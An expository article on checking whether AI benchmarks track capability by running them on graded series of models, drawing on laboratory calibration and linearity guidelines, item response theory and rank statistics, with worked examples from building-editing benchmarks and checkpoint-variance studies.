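# Testing AI evaluations against a graded series of models of known capability

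## What a calibration curve is and what it asks of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that people use to estimate how capable an AI model is. It is a measuring instrument, and instruments can misread. An evaluation may give a weak model and a strong one the same score, or rank them the wrong way round. One way to find out is to run it on a *graded series*: a set of models whose order of capability the tester already knows from the way their developers made them. One model may have read more text in training than the next, for example, or may be a damaged copy of it. A model's place in the series is its *level*, and the plot of score against level is the evaluation's *calibration curve*. (Machine-learning researchers also use that name for a plot of a model's stated confidence against its accuracy, which is a different tool.)

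*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that benchmark results are inferences rather than direct measurements, because reading a score as evidence of capability already assumes something about what capability at the task is. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, gives an example of this inference going wrong. A coding benchmark gives very stable scores across runs, but its questions come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that trained on that site. Repeating the test would never expose the problem. The chapter considers an evaluation valid if the ability exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. Raising a model's ability while changing nothing else should therefore raise its score. The chapter concedes that such clean interventions are rare. A graded series of models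 is a practical approximation to one.

### The laboratory procedure

To find out how much of a drug a tablet contains, a chemist uses an instrument that gives an indirect reading, such as how much light a solution absorbs. The chemist first measures standards, which are samples of known concentration, and fits a curve through the readings. The chemist then measures the unknown sample, finds its reading on the curve and looks up the corresponding concentration. JCGM, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines calibration as two steps, establishing the relation between known values and readings and then using it to turn a new reading into a result. Both steps carry uncertainties. JCGM's *calibration curve* entry describes the curve as a one-to-one relation that does not supply a measurement result by itself, because it contains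 no information about uncertainty.

The simplest calibration curve is a straight line. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) sets out how drug laboratories should check for one. They test at least five concentrations spread across the range, fit a line by least squares, and report the plot with its slope, intercept and correlation coefficient. They also look at the residuals, which are the gaps between the points and the line. If the points lie above the line in the middle and below it at both ends, the true relation is curved, even if the correlation is high.

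No instrument responds usefully to every concentration. The *working range* runs from the lowest to the highest concentration for which results are reliable. Near its bottom, the agency distinguishes two limits. The *detection limit* is the smallest amount that the procedure can tell from nothing at all, and the *quantitation limit* is the smallest amount that it can state as a number with suitable accuracy. Both depend on the noise in the reading and on how steeply the reading climbs:

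detection limit = 3.3σ / S  quantitation limit = 10σ / S

Here σ is the standard deviation of the response, which chemists often take from repeated readings of a *blank* (a sample with none of the substance in it), and S is the slope of the calibration curve. At the top of the range, the reading approaches a maximum and adding more of the substance barely moves it, which is called *saturation*. If the concentrations span a wide enough range, the curve for an immunoassay, a test that uses antibodies, can flatten at both ends, making it S-shaped. The agency accepts such a curve, but the laboratory has to fit a suitable S-shaped function, and the converted results, rather than the raw readings, must be proportional to the true values.

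Medical laboratories have a separate guideline on linearity from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), and evaluators of AI could repeat two mistakes from its earlier versions. *Evaluation of Linearity of Quantitative Measurement Procedures* (McEnroe, Durham and colleagues, 2020) defines a procedure as linear when, on average, measured value = k × true value, with k a positive constant. The first version of the test, in 1986, compared the scatter of points around the fitted line with the scatter between repeat measurements. A very precise instrument could therefore fail because of a trivial bend, while a noisy one could pass despite a serious bend. Under the 2001 and 2003 versions, laboratories checked whether a straight line fitted better than a parabola or a cubic. That rule put no condition on the line's slope, so a test whose readings hardly fell as the sample grew more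 dilute could still count as linear. Under the 2020 edition, laboratories set an allowable deviation from linearity and check every concentration against it.

One of its worked examples uses ten dilutions of a single strong sample, each measured twice, with an allowable deviation of 10%. The full-strength sample averages 529 units per litre, the half-strength sample 292 and the one-tenth-strength sample 51. An ordinary least-squares line through zero, fitted to all ten averages, has a slope of about 559. The middle samples mostly lie a few percent above the line and the two ends lie below it, the weakest by about 8%. The procedure passes because this slight bend is too small to matter for the purpose. When a curve deviates too far from the line, the claim of linearity is limited to the range where the fit is close enough. In CLSI's *Developer Validation of Linearity*, one example test follows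 a straight line up to a value of 12 and then drops below it, so its linearity interval is 1 to 12.

### Six invented models

Suppose a developer trains one language model and saves a copy each time the amount of training text doubles. The developer measures text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The evaluation under test has 400 questions with four options each. The answer key is wrong on 16 questions, so a model that answers every question correctly scores 96%.

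| Model | Level (billions of tokens) | Score | Part of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 26% | floor |
| B | 10 | 45% | rising stretch |
| C | 20 | 70% | end of the rise, start of the plateau |
| D | 40 | 70% | plateau |
| E | 80 | 95% | ceiling |
| F | 160 | 96% | ceiling |

Model A is at the *floor*. Guessing yields 25% on average, and on 400 questions a guesser's score varies with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. A's 26% is therefore what a blank would give, and a model with half of A's training would probably score about the same. Under the laboratory's 3.3σ rule, the detection limit is about 7 points above guessing, so a model needs roughly 32% before the evaluator can say that it has any of the ability. B, at 45%, clearly has some, but it just misses the 47% that the stricter 10σ rule requires before a chemist would put a figure on how much.

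The evaluation works well from A to C, where scores rise by an average of 22 points per doubling. Between C and D the curve reaches a *plateau*, a flat stretch below the ceiling. A new model that scores 70% could belong anywhere from 20 to 40 billion tokens, so the curve is no longer one-to-one and the second step of calibration fails. The evaluation may have no questions of the right difficulty to separate C from D, or the model may have learned nothing relevant between the two copies. A chemist can rule out the equivalent of the second explanation, because a standard of 40 units contains twice as much of the substance as one of 20.

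E and F are at the *ceiling*, the highest attainable score, and differ by four questions. The evaluation is saturated for models this good, meaning that it no longer separates them, even though F was trained on twice as much text as E. The ceiling can be below 100%, as with the faulty answer key. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of prices and quality in AI services, measures saturation by the share of leading models that score within a set distance of a benchmark's ceiling. With that distance set at 5 points, three of the benchmarks in its data are saturated.

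The working range of the invented evaluation thus runs from a little above A to a little below E, with a gap in the middle. Real evaluations can have narrow working ranges. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, complain that many benchmarks either saturate early in training or give small models scores near zero. They built a benchmark of 7,000 how-to tasks partly to avoid this, and report that it ranks models from a one-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens up to GPT-5.

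### Making a graded series

How a tester can build such a series depends on how developers train models. A language model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called its *parameters* or weights. In *pretraining*, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it, and the training program adjusts the parameters to give the correct token a higher probability. The *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69.

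*Compute* is the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations. A common estimate, also used in *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the smallest training run that Chang and colleagues mention, this is 6 × 1 billion × 200 billion, or about 10²¹ operations. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It is one kind of *post-training*, the general name for what developers do to a model after pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, rather than from larger models alone. A level stated in pretraining tokens doesn't account for either of these sources of improvement.

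Chance affects a model's score through the *seed*, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Magnusson and colleagues trained their billion-parameter models three times each with different seeds, and for some training sets the standard deviation between runs reached 2 points of accuracy on most tasks. A gap like the one between E and F could easily reverse in a second run.

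The easiest way to get a graded series is to use *checkpoints*, the copies that developers save during a training run. One run supplies every level, and the model's size and design stay the same. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses seven checkpoints from the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI: before any training, after about 8.4 billion, 50 billion, 500 billion, 2 trillion and 4 trillion tokens, and at the end of the first stage. The untrained copy is roughly equivalent to the chemist's blank. Later stages are harder to use as standards. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers ran the second stage of the 32-billion model twice, with the data in different orders, and averaged the resulting weights, so the number of tokens the averaged model has read depends partly on how they are counted.

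A second method is to control the training data. Magnusson and colleagues pretrained models on 25 different bodies of text, including blends of DCLM-Baseline and an older collection, Dolma 1.7, in which DCLM-Baseline made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the text. McEnroe and colleagues describe almost the same method for chemical standards, which a laboratory can prepare by mixing a strong and a weak sample in set proportions. Controlling the data suits an evaluation of one ability, because the tester can vary the share of relevant text and keep the total amount of text fixed.

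The tester can also start from a finished model and damage it by known amounts. One way is *quantization*, which stores the parameters with fewer digits of precision, usually to save memory. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the damage as the accuracy of the full-precision model minus that of the quantized copy, for three model families on five Bangla benchmarks. The difference can be negative, meaning that the quantized copy scored higher, and the study keeps such values unchanged. Negative values are awkward for calibration because either the evaluation has misranked the two models or quantization did not harm the ability being tested.

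### Known order and known amount

Laboratories do not always know the concentration of their strongest sample, but they can still test linearity without it. McEnroe and colleagues point out that it is enough to know how the true values of the samples relate to each other, and mixing the samples fixes those relationships. For example, a half-strength dilution has half the concentration of the original, whatever that concentration is.

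Nothing guarantees this for models. Model C was trained on twice as many tokens as B, but tokens measure training input, and nobody knows whether C is twice as capable, or 10% more capable, or what either phrase would mean. A tester can usually claim only that C is better than B, and even that sometimes needs checking. Levels of this kind give an order without amounts. JCGM's entry for *ordinal quantity* describes the same situation in other fields, and its examples include Rockwell hardness, the octane number of petrol and a patient's rating of pain from zero to five. Differences and ratios between such quantities have no physical meaning.

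This decides what a graded series can test. A curve is *monotonic* if the score never falls as the level rises, so checking it requires only the order of the levels. The six invented models pass, since a plateau is not a fall. A curve is *proportional* if equal steps in capability bring equal rises in score, so checking it requires a scale that defines equal steps. For models A, B and C, the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Counted in doublings, the two steps between them are equal and the score rises by 19 points and then 25, so the curve steepens. Counted in tokens, the steps are 5 billion and 10 billion, and the gain per billion drops from 3.8 points to 2.5, so the curve flattens. Neither count is wrong. Relabelling the levels without changing their order never affects whether a curve is monotonic, but almost any relabelling can change whether it is proportional.

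Researchers who want to measure how much more capable one model is than another have to assume a scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on one line by assuming that accuracy rises roughly in step with capability, except where a benchmark is too easy or too hard, which gives an S-shaped curve. This is a reasonable way to compare models across many tests, but it is not evidence that any of those tests is proportional, because the method assumes proportionality in the middle of the range. *The Price of Intelligence* raises a more basic doubt about its own estimates, which is that the data leave open whether capability has one dimension or several. If it has several, two models may have no single order, let alone a distance between them.

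*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that leaderboards routinely treat judges' ratings on scales such as 1 to 10 as if the steps were equal. This error can reverse the direction of an estimated effect, and collecting more data does not fix it. The same caution applies to the levels of a graded series. If the score drops between two levels by more than chance explains, the tester can conclude that something is wrong with the evaluation or the assumed order, even without a unit of capability. But the tester needs to know how far apart the models were to judge whether a rise of 19 points followed by one of 25 is proportional to capability.

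## Theory: the curve a score should trace and how to test it

Developers can only infer a model's ability from its answers to questions, as schools do with pupils. Educational testers do this with *item response theory*, a family of formulas for the probability that a test-taker of a given ability answers a given question, or *item*, correctly. Applied to a graded series of models, the formulas predict the shape a sound evaluation's calibration curve should have, where it should flatten, and how precisely a score measures a model's ability.

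### The curve for one question

The two-parameter formula is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the item's *discrimination*, which sets how sharply success depends on ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model one unit below the difficulty succeeds 27% of the time and a model one unit above it 73%. If a is 3, those figures become 5% and 95%. This S-shaped curve, called the *logistic* curve, is steepest where θ equals b, with a slope of a/4, and nearly flat far from that point.

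On a multiple-choice question even a hopeless model sometimes guesses right, so a third parameter, c, raises the floor:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes c as the probability that a minimally capable model answers correctly. With four options, c is about 0.25, so the curve runs from 25% to 100% and its midpoint is 62.5%. The slope at the midpoint is three-quarters of what it would be without guessing, so the same difference in ability produces a smaller difference in score.

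Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, fitted these formulas to the answers of 172 language models on 22 datasets. They started with the simplest version, the Rasch model, which assumes that all items have the same discrimination and that nobody guesses. Adding discrimination and guessing parameters did not improve the predictions, probably, they think, because 172 models are too few to estimate so many extra parameters. In contrast, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

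The two results are compatible if items differ but the differences are hard to estimate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* gives some evidence for that. On the AdvBench benchmark, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one fit kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in a second. Adding assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68%. A tester with nine checkpoints could not estimate a slope for every question and would have to take the estimates from a larger collection of models.

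The formulas also assume that one number describes a model's ability. Truong and colleagues tested this by comparing a single ability per model with a separate ability for each dataset. They measured the fit by how often the formula gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. On answers held back from the fitting, the rate was 83% with a single ability and 87% with separate abilities. A single ability therefore fits nearly as well, though much of that fit comes from differences in question difficulty rather than in model ability.

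### Many questions and wrong answer keys

An evaluation's expected score is the average of its items' curves. This average is the same S as before if all the items are equally hard, and a longer, gentler S if their difficulties vary.

The table compares two invented tests, each with 100 questions that all have a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. Every question in the first test has a difficulty of 0, while the difficulties in the second run evenly from −4 to 4. For several abilities, the table shows the expected score and the standard error of the ability that a tester would infer from that score.

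| Model's ability | Equal difficulty: score | Equal difficulty: error in ability | Varied difficulty: score | Varied difficulty: error in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 50% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | 73% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 | 84% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.75 | 91% | 0.40 |

Scores between 10% and 90% cover abilities from −2.2 to 2.2 on the first test and from −3.8 to 3.8 on the second. But the second test is less precise in the middle, where its curve is only half as steep and its error is over 40% larger. It would need about twice as many questions to match the first test's precision there. The first test is better for neighbouring checkpoints of similar ability, provided its difficulty matches their ability. The second is better for a series that runs from an untrained model to a finished one, because the first would leave most of those models at the floor or the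 ceiling.

The errors in the table come from *Fisher information*, which for one item is a²P(1 − P) and is largest when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty. The information in a whole test is the sum over its items, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of that sum. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used this formula to simulate a training run of 50 checkpoints on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The most informative items were very easy ones at the start of the run and very hard ones at the end, so the paper proposes choosing different items for each model.

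If roughly half the questions are easy and roughly half are hard, with few in between, the average curve rises, flattens and rises again. That would produce the plateau between the invented models C and D, even if D really was more able. But the curve should never fall, because each question's curve rises with ability and so their average does too.

A question with a wrong answer key breaks this rule. Suppose that the key to a four-option question marks a wrong option as correct. A model that knows nothing picks that option a quarter of the time, while a model that knows the answer never does, so this item's curve *falls* from 25% to zero. If a share w of the keys is wrong, the items are otherwise alike, and a model's mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options, then

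expected score = c + (1 − c − w) × L

where L is the logistic curve without guessing. The floor stays at c and the ceiling drops to 1 − w. In the invented evaluation, with 16 wrong keys among 400, the curve runs from 25% to 96% and is about 5% less steep than it should be. Weak models lose nothing and the strongest lose the full four points. A few wrong keys scattered at random cannot make the whole curve turn down. If they cluster among the hardest questions, however, the score could fall near the top of the range, where those questions are the only ones still separating models.

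Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination questions have wrong labels. They checked their method against a hand-corrected version of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A random draw of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 when the questions were chosen for how informative they were.

Evaluations that use programs to check work can also have wrong answer keys. *Learning to Edit IFC Building Models* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents IfcEditBench, a set of 1,990 tasks in which an AI model edits a digital model of a real building in IFC, an open file format. Four programs check each edit. A building practitioner reviewed 30 edits by one of the paper's models, felt able to judge 21, and agreed with the programs on 19. In one of the two disagreements, the practitioner accepted an edit that moved a wall and adjusted the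 room next to it, but the programs rejected it. The building's file did not record that the wall bounded that room, so the programs treated the adjustment as unwanted damage and would fail a better model for the same reason.

### How the scoring rule bends the curve

If a task needs ten correct steps in a row, and a model independently gets each step right with probability p, the model completes the task with probability p^10. A tester could also report the length of the longest task that the model completes half the time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives this length as log(0.5) / log(p) steps.

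| Success on one step | Success on ten steps in a row | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 35% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 69 steps |

All three columns rank the same three models in the same order. In the first column, the two gaps between neighbouring models are about equal. In the second, the upper gap is more than twice the lower one, and in the third it is nearly twenty times as large. An apparently sudden leap in scores on ten-step tasks can therefore reflect steady progress on single steps, although researchers dispute how much this explains the "emergent" abilities that seem to appear abruptly as models grow.

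Independence is a strong assumption. An edit passes IfcEditBench only if it passes all four checks, and an untrained 27-billion-parameter model passed the individual checks on 98.8%, 65.6%, 80.9% and 95.7% of tasks. If the failures were independent, it would have passed all four on 50% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues report 59%, because failures tend to occur on the same tasks. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes would also do better than p^10. These corrections don't change the direction of the bend, but its size has to be estimated from data.

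All-or-nothing scoring can also leave every model in a series with a score near zero. *BIM-Edit* (2026), another benchmark for editing models of buildings, gives partial credit for geometry, element properties, and the connections between elements. The best of seven AI models averaged 49.5%, but none fully solved more than 3.4% of the 324 tasks, so a strict pass mark would hardly have separated them.

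Some tasks have no natural maximum, such as making a program run faster. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) compares ways to score them. A score that stops rising once a model matches a reference solution misses any improvement beyond that point. If the score is instead the model's improvement over a baseline divided by the reference solution's improvement, a few tasks with enormous ranges dominate the total. In the study's data, 5% of the tasks supplied 79% of the total. Taking logarithms first cut that share to 11%. For quantities such as running time, the paper recommends the logarithmic score with upper and lower limits.

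### Why proportionality depends on the scale

Item response theory places every model on a numerical scale, θ. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives such a score as a hypothetical example of an *interval scale*, on which the zero point is arbitrary but equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, as with degrees Celsius. But θ has this property, and so supplies the missing unit of capability, only if we assume the logistic formula, and the data do not require that form.

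To see why, set a to 1 and define a new ability t = e^θ and a new difficulty d = e^b. The two-parameter formula becomes

P = t / (t + d)

Every predicted probability is the same as before, so no set of answers, however large, can distinguish the two versions. The curve is an S when plotted against θ, but when plotted against t it rises fastest at the start and flattens from then on. Three models at 0, 1 and 2 on the θ scale are equally spaced, while on the t scale they are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the upper gap is nearly three times the lower one. Fogelson and colleagues describe the same pair of scales in games, where a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a "strength" that predicts win rates through this same fraction.

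Fogelson and colleagues also show that the choice of measure can change the answer to whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones as computing improves. The gap in accuracy on a fixed benchmark must eventually close, because no model can exceed 100%, but the gap in the logarithm of 1/error need not. That logarithm grows by the same amount every time the error rate halves, so a rise from 90% to 95% accuracy counts the same as a rise from 95% to 97.5%. Under one standard estimate of how training improves models, each halving takes about 90 times more compute. They conclude that the right measure depends on what people want from the model, and I see no way for a calibration curve to settle that.

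A practical compromise is to stretch the ends of the score. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark results, tries out the *logit*, log(s / (100 − s)), where s is the score in per cent. On this scale, the rise from 50% to 60% is as large as the rise from 95% to 96.6%. If all the questions are equally hard and nobody guesses, the logit turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line against θ. If difficulty varies or guessing puts a floor under the scores, the line is only roughly straight. A claim that an evaluation is proportional is incomplete until the tester names the scale, preferably before looking at the scores.

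### From noise in the score to error in capability

Suppose that a model's score comes out a little too high by chance. Reading across to the calibration curve and down to the capability axis, the tester will place the model too far to the right, and the flatter the curve, the larger the mistake. For small errors,

error in capability = noise in score / slope of the curve

This is the same division as in the laboratory's detection limit, except that the slope changes along the curve. On a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 1, the slope at score s is a × s × (1 − s), which is 0.25a at 50% and 0.0475a at 95%. With the same noise at both scores, the error in capability is therefore about 5.3 times larger at 95%. The research group Epoch AI uses the logistic formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to place models on an index. If a score of 50% on some benchmark fixed a model's place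 on that index to within 0.75 points, a score of 95% would fix it only to within about 4 points.

The noise usually differs between scores of 50% and 95%, however. On a test with N right-or-wrong questions, the chance variation in the score s is √(s(1 − s)/N), which shrinks near the ceiling. With this included, the error at 95% is about 2.3 times the error at 50%, not 5.3 times. The larger figure applies when the noise has another source and doesn't shrink, for example because some models are better at this benchmark than their general capability would suggest. That scatter also tends to be smaller near the ends of the curve than in the middle, so 5.3 is probably too high for most benchmarks.

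A test measures ability less precisely near its guessing floor than near its ceiling. Suppose a weak model scores 30% and a strong model scores 95% on a 400-question test with four options and equally hard items. Both scores are 5 points from an end of the curve, where the curve is equally steep. But guessing adds noise to the weak model's score, which has a standard error of 2.3 points, against 1.1 for the strong model. With a discrimination of 1, the error in inferred ability is about 0.5 units for the weak model and 0.23 for the strong one, compared with 0.13 for a model at the midpoint of the curve, 62.5%.

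Adding questions reduces this kind of noise but doesn't remove a consistent bias. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, compared models' accuracy on the original wording of benchmark questions with their accuracy on reworded versions. They found a systematic difference in 38 of 56 combinations of model and task, reaching about 15 points in the worst cases. The direction varied from model to model with no visible pattern. A bias that raises some models' scores and lowers others' can reverse their order in a series, whereas a bias that moved every score by the same amount would leave the order intact.

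### Testing for order and for a straight line

*Kendall's tau* measures how well a series keeps its order. The tester takes every pair of models and counts the pairs in which the higher-level model also has the higher score (C) and the pairs in which it has the lower one (D). With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

A tau of 1 means that every pair is in order, −1 that every pair is reversed, and 0 that the two kinds balance. The six invented models have 15 pairs, of which 14 are in order and one, C and D, is tied. Their tau is 14/15, or 0.93. A plateau thus lowers tau slightly, although the curve is still monotonic. (Other versions of tau adjust for ties.)

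*Spearman's correlation* uses ranks. The tester ranks the models by level and again by score, and takes the difference d between each model's two ranks. If there are no ties,

Spearman's correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

This correlation squares the differences in rank, so one badly misplaced model lowers it more than several small swaps do. Hofmann and colleagues use its absolute value to measure how steadily scores rise during training. For one model on HellaSwag, it was 0.91 when they scored accuracy on random questions and 0.99 when they chose questions to suit each checkpoint and estimated its ability. Anyone using the measure to test an evaluation should keep the sign, because otherwise a benchmark on which every checkpoint did worse than the last would get a perfect 1.

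Neither statistic can detect curvature. For that, a tester can use a *lack-of-fit test*, the approach that the laboratories' 1986 linearity guideline took. It needs at least two readings at each level. The tester fits a straight line and splits the scatter around it into two parts, the scatter of repeat readings around their own average and the distance of those averages from the line. If the relation is truly straight, both parts reflect only chance and should be of similar size once each is divided by its *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information behind it:

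F = (lack-of-fit sum of squares / (m − 2)) / (repeat-reading sum of squares / (n − m))

Here m is the number of levels and n the number of readings.

Suppose that the developer of the invented models had trained A to D twice with different seeds, and that the scores were 25% and 27%, 44% and 46%, 68% and 72%, and 69% and 71%. The best straight line through these scores rises by 15.7 points with each doubling of training text. It passes 9.4 points below the average for C and 6.3 points above the average for D. The lack-of-fit part is 276.6 with 2 degrees of freedom and the repeat part is 14 with 4, so F is about 40. If the true relationship were a straight line, chance would push F above 6.9 only one time in twenty, so the test rejects the line. The repeats have to be separate training runs. Running one checkpoint through the evaluation twice would capture only a small part of the chance variation,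 and the test would reject the line too often. As the laboratories discovered, a very precise test can also reject a straight line because of a bend too small to matter, so the tester should look at the size of the deviations as well as at F.

### Nine checkpoints on three benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues provide a real series to try this on. They took a 27-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned on successful edits and trained it further by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts, here those that pass all four checks. They report the scores of nine checkpoints, from step 0 to step 100, on three benchmarks, IfcEditBench, BIM-Edit and BIBIMBAP. BIBIMBAP consists of 100 small tasks of creating, reading, updating and deleting parts of a building model, with partial credit for each check passed (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026). In the table, the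 number in brackets after each score is its rank in the column, from 1 for the lowest to 9 for the highest, and the last three rows are calculated from the scores.

| Training step | IfcEditBench | BIM-Edit | BIBIMBAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.29 (1) | 54.76 (1) | 59.83 (3) |
| 10 | 90.15 (2) | 58.00 (4) | 65.83 (9) |
| 20 | 90.25 (4) | 58.68 (6) | 59.17 (2) |
| 25 | 90.20 (3) | 58.78 (7) | 63.50 (5) |
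| 30 | 90.35 (5) | 57.05 (3) | 63.00 (4) |
| 40 | 90.80 (6) | 59.51 (9) | 64.50 (8) |
| 50 | 91.46 (7) | 58.23 (5) | 64.33 (7) |
| 75 | 92.01 (9) | 59.49 (8) | 57.25 (1) |
| 100 | 91.76 (8) | 56.94 (2) | 63.83 (6) |
| Pairs in order, of 36 | 34 | 22 | 18 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

If the nine scores fell in random order, tau would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.27. BIM-Edit's 0.22 is therefore no evidence of a trend. IfcEditBench's 0.89 is strong evidence, since only 44 of the 362,880 possible orders of nine models have two or fewer pairs reversed. The exact figure is partly due to chance, though, because the four checkpoints from step 10 to step 30 lie within 0.2 points of each other, and tau would fall to 0.61 if all the pairs among them were reversed.

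Each checkpoint has only one IfcEditBench score, so a lack-of-fit test is impossible. Plotted against training steps, the scores lie below the best straight line at both ends and above it everywhere between, but the largest deviation is only 1.1 points. Over half the total gain came in the first ten steps.

Much of the difference between the IfcEditBench and BIBIMBAP results comes from the number of tasks, so it doesn't show that IfcEditBench works and BIBIMBAP doesn't. On 100 right-or-wrong tasks, a score of 63% has a standard error of √(0.63 × 0.37/100), or about 5 points, which is more than the whole gain of 3.5 points on IfcEditBench. BIBIMBAP's standard error is somewhat lower because partial credit makes scores on single tasks vary less. Comparisons between checkpoints are also more precise than this suggests, because all nine attempted the same tasks and an unusually hard set would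 lower every score. The confidence intervals that Zhang and colleagues give for differences between models on BIBIMBAP imply standard errors of roughly 2 to 4 points. Some of that noise comes from variation between runs of the same model. When Kujat and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash three times, its overall score had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. They acknowledge that 100 tasks is limited and plan to add more.

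If the true score on a flawless benchmark rises by 3.5 points in eight equal steps, the expected tau depends on the standard error of the difference between any two checkpoints. With a standard error of 3 points, roughly as on BIBIMBAP, the expected tau is only about 0.36, and a result of zero would not be very surprising. With a standard error of 0.7 points, as on IfcEditBench, the expected tau is about 0.83. A benchmark as noisy per task as BIBIMBAP would need nearly 19,000 tasks to make neighbouring checkpoints differ by two standard errors.

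BIBIMBAP's 15 creation tasks also couldn't show any improvement, because the model already scored 100% on them at step 0. Its scores on the 30 updating and deleting tasks were the same at step 100 as at step 0. The entire 4-point difference between the two steps came from the 55 reading tasks, where the number of correct answers rose from 29 to 33.

BIM-Edit has a different weakness, which may not come from the benchmark itself. Its official scoring program is not public, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a substitute and tuned it to match published results. On average, the substitute comes within a few points of a model's official overall score, but on single tasks it is off by about 20 points, and on tasks that update an existing element its scores barely correlate with the official ones. From step 10 onwards, the checkpoints differ by at most 2.6 points, so the substitute's errors could easily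 cause a low tau.

The assumed order of the models may be wrong as well. The number of training steps measures how much a model has practised passing four particular checks. IfcEditBench scores models with those same checks, on tasks built from the same templates as the training tasks, so its high tau shows that the models improved at what they practised. It is a further assumption that the model at step 75 is better at editing buildings in general than the model at step 25. If that assumption is false, a flat curve on the other two benchmarks is correct. Tau measures how well two orders agree, so it cannot show which of them is wrong.

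Comparing models that are further apart in skill helps to separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues also report scores for the model before any of their training, after fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning. It scored 52.7, 59.8 and 63.8 on BIBIMBAP, and 35.3, 54.8 and 56.9 on BIM-Edit. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters scored 30.3, 52.1 and 54.5 on BIBIMBAP at the same stages, and 21.5, 50.5 and 55.2 on BIM-Edit. Both benchmarks put both series in the expected order, as IfcEditBench does. Three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, so one such series would prove little, but the gains from fine-tuning are mostly far larger than the noise. BIBIMBAP and BIM-Edit can evidently detect large improvements in this skill, though the nine checkpoints were too closely spaced for either.

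## Experiments with checkpoints from one training run

The nine checkpoints of the building-model study came from a single training run, so the scores alone could not show how many of the dips were due to chance. Madaan, Singh and colleagues could estimate this in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) because they ran the same training ten times. Their models have 7 billion parameters and follow the design of Meta's Llama 2. The runs differed only in the seed for the starting parameters, and all used the training text in the same order. They saved a copy of each model every 10 billion tokens, up to 210 billion, giving ten graded series of 21 levels each.

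They ran all 210 checkpoints on 13 benchmarks. For each run, they calculated Kendall's tau between the order of the checkpoints and the order of the scores. The table shows a selection. Its last two columns compare a discrete metric, which counts right answers, with a continuous one based on the probabilities the model assigns to answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | Guessing | Average final score | Standard deviation between seeds | Tau, discrete | Tau, continuous |
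|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 25% | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 14,042 | 25% | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 1,165 | 25% | 39.7% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 0% | 11.9% | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 1,319 | 0% | 4.1% | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 50% | 78.8% | 2.15 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
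| AGIEval (exam questions) | 2,546 | 20% | 23.4% | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| MMLU, standard format | 14,042 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

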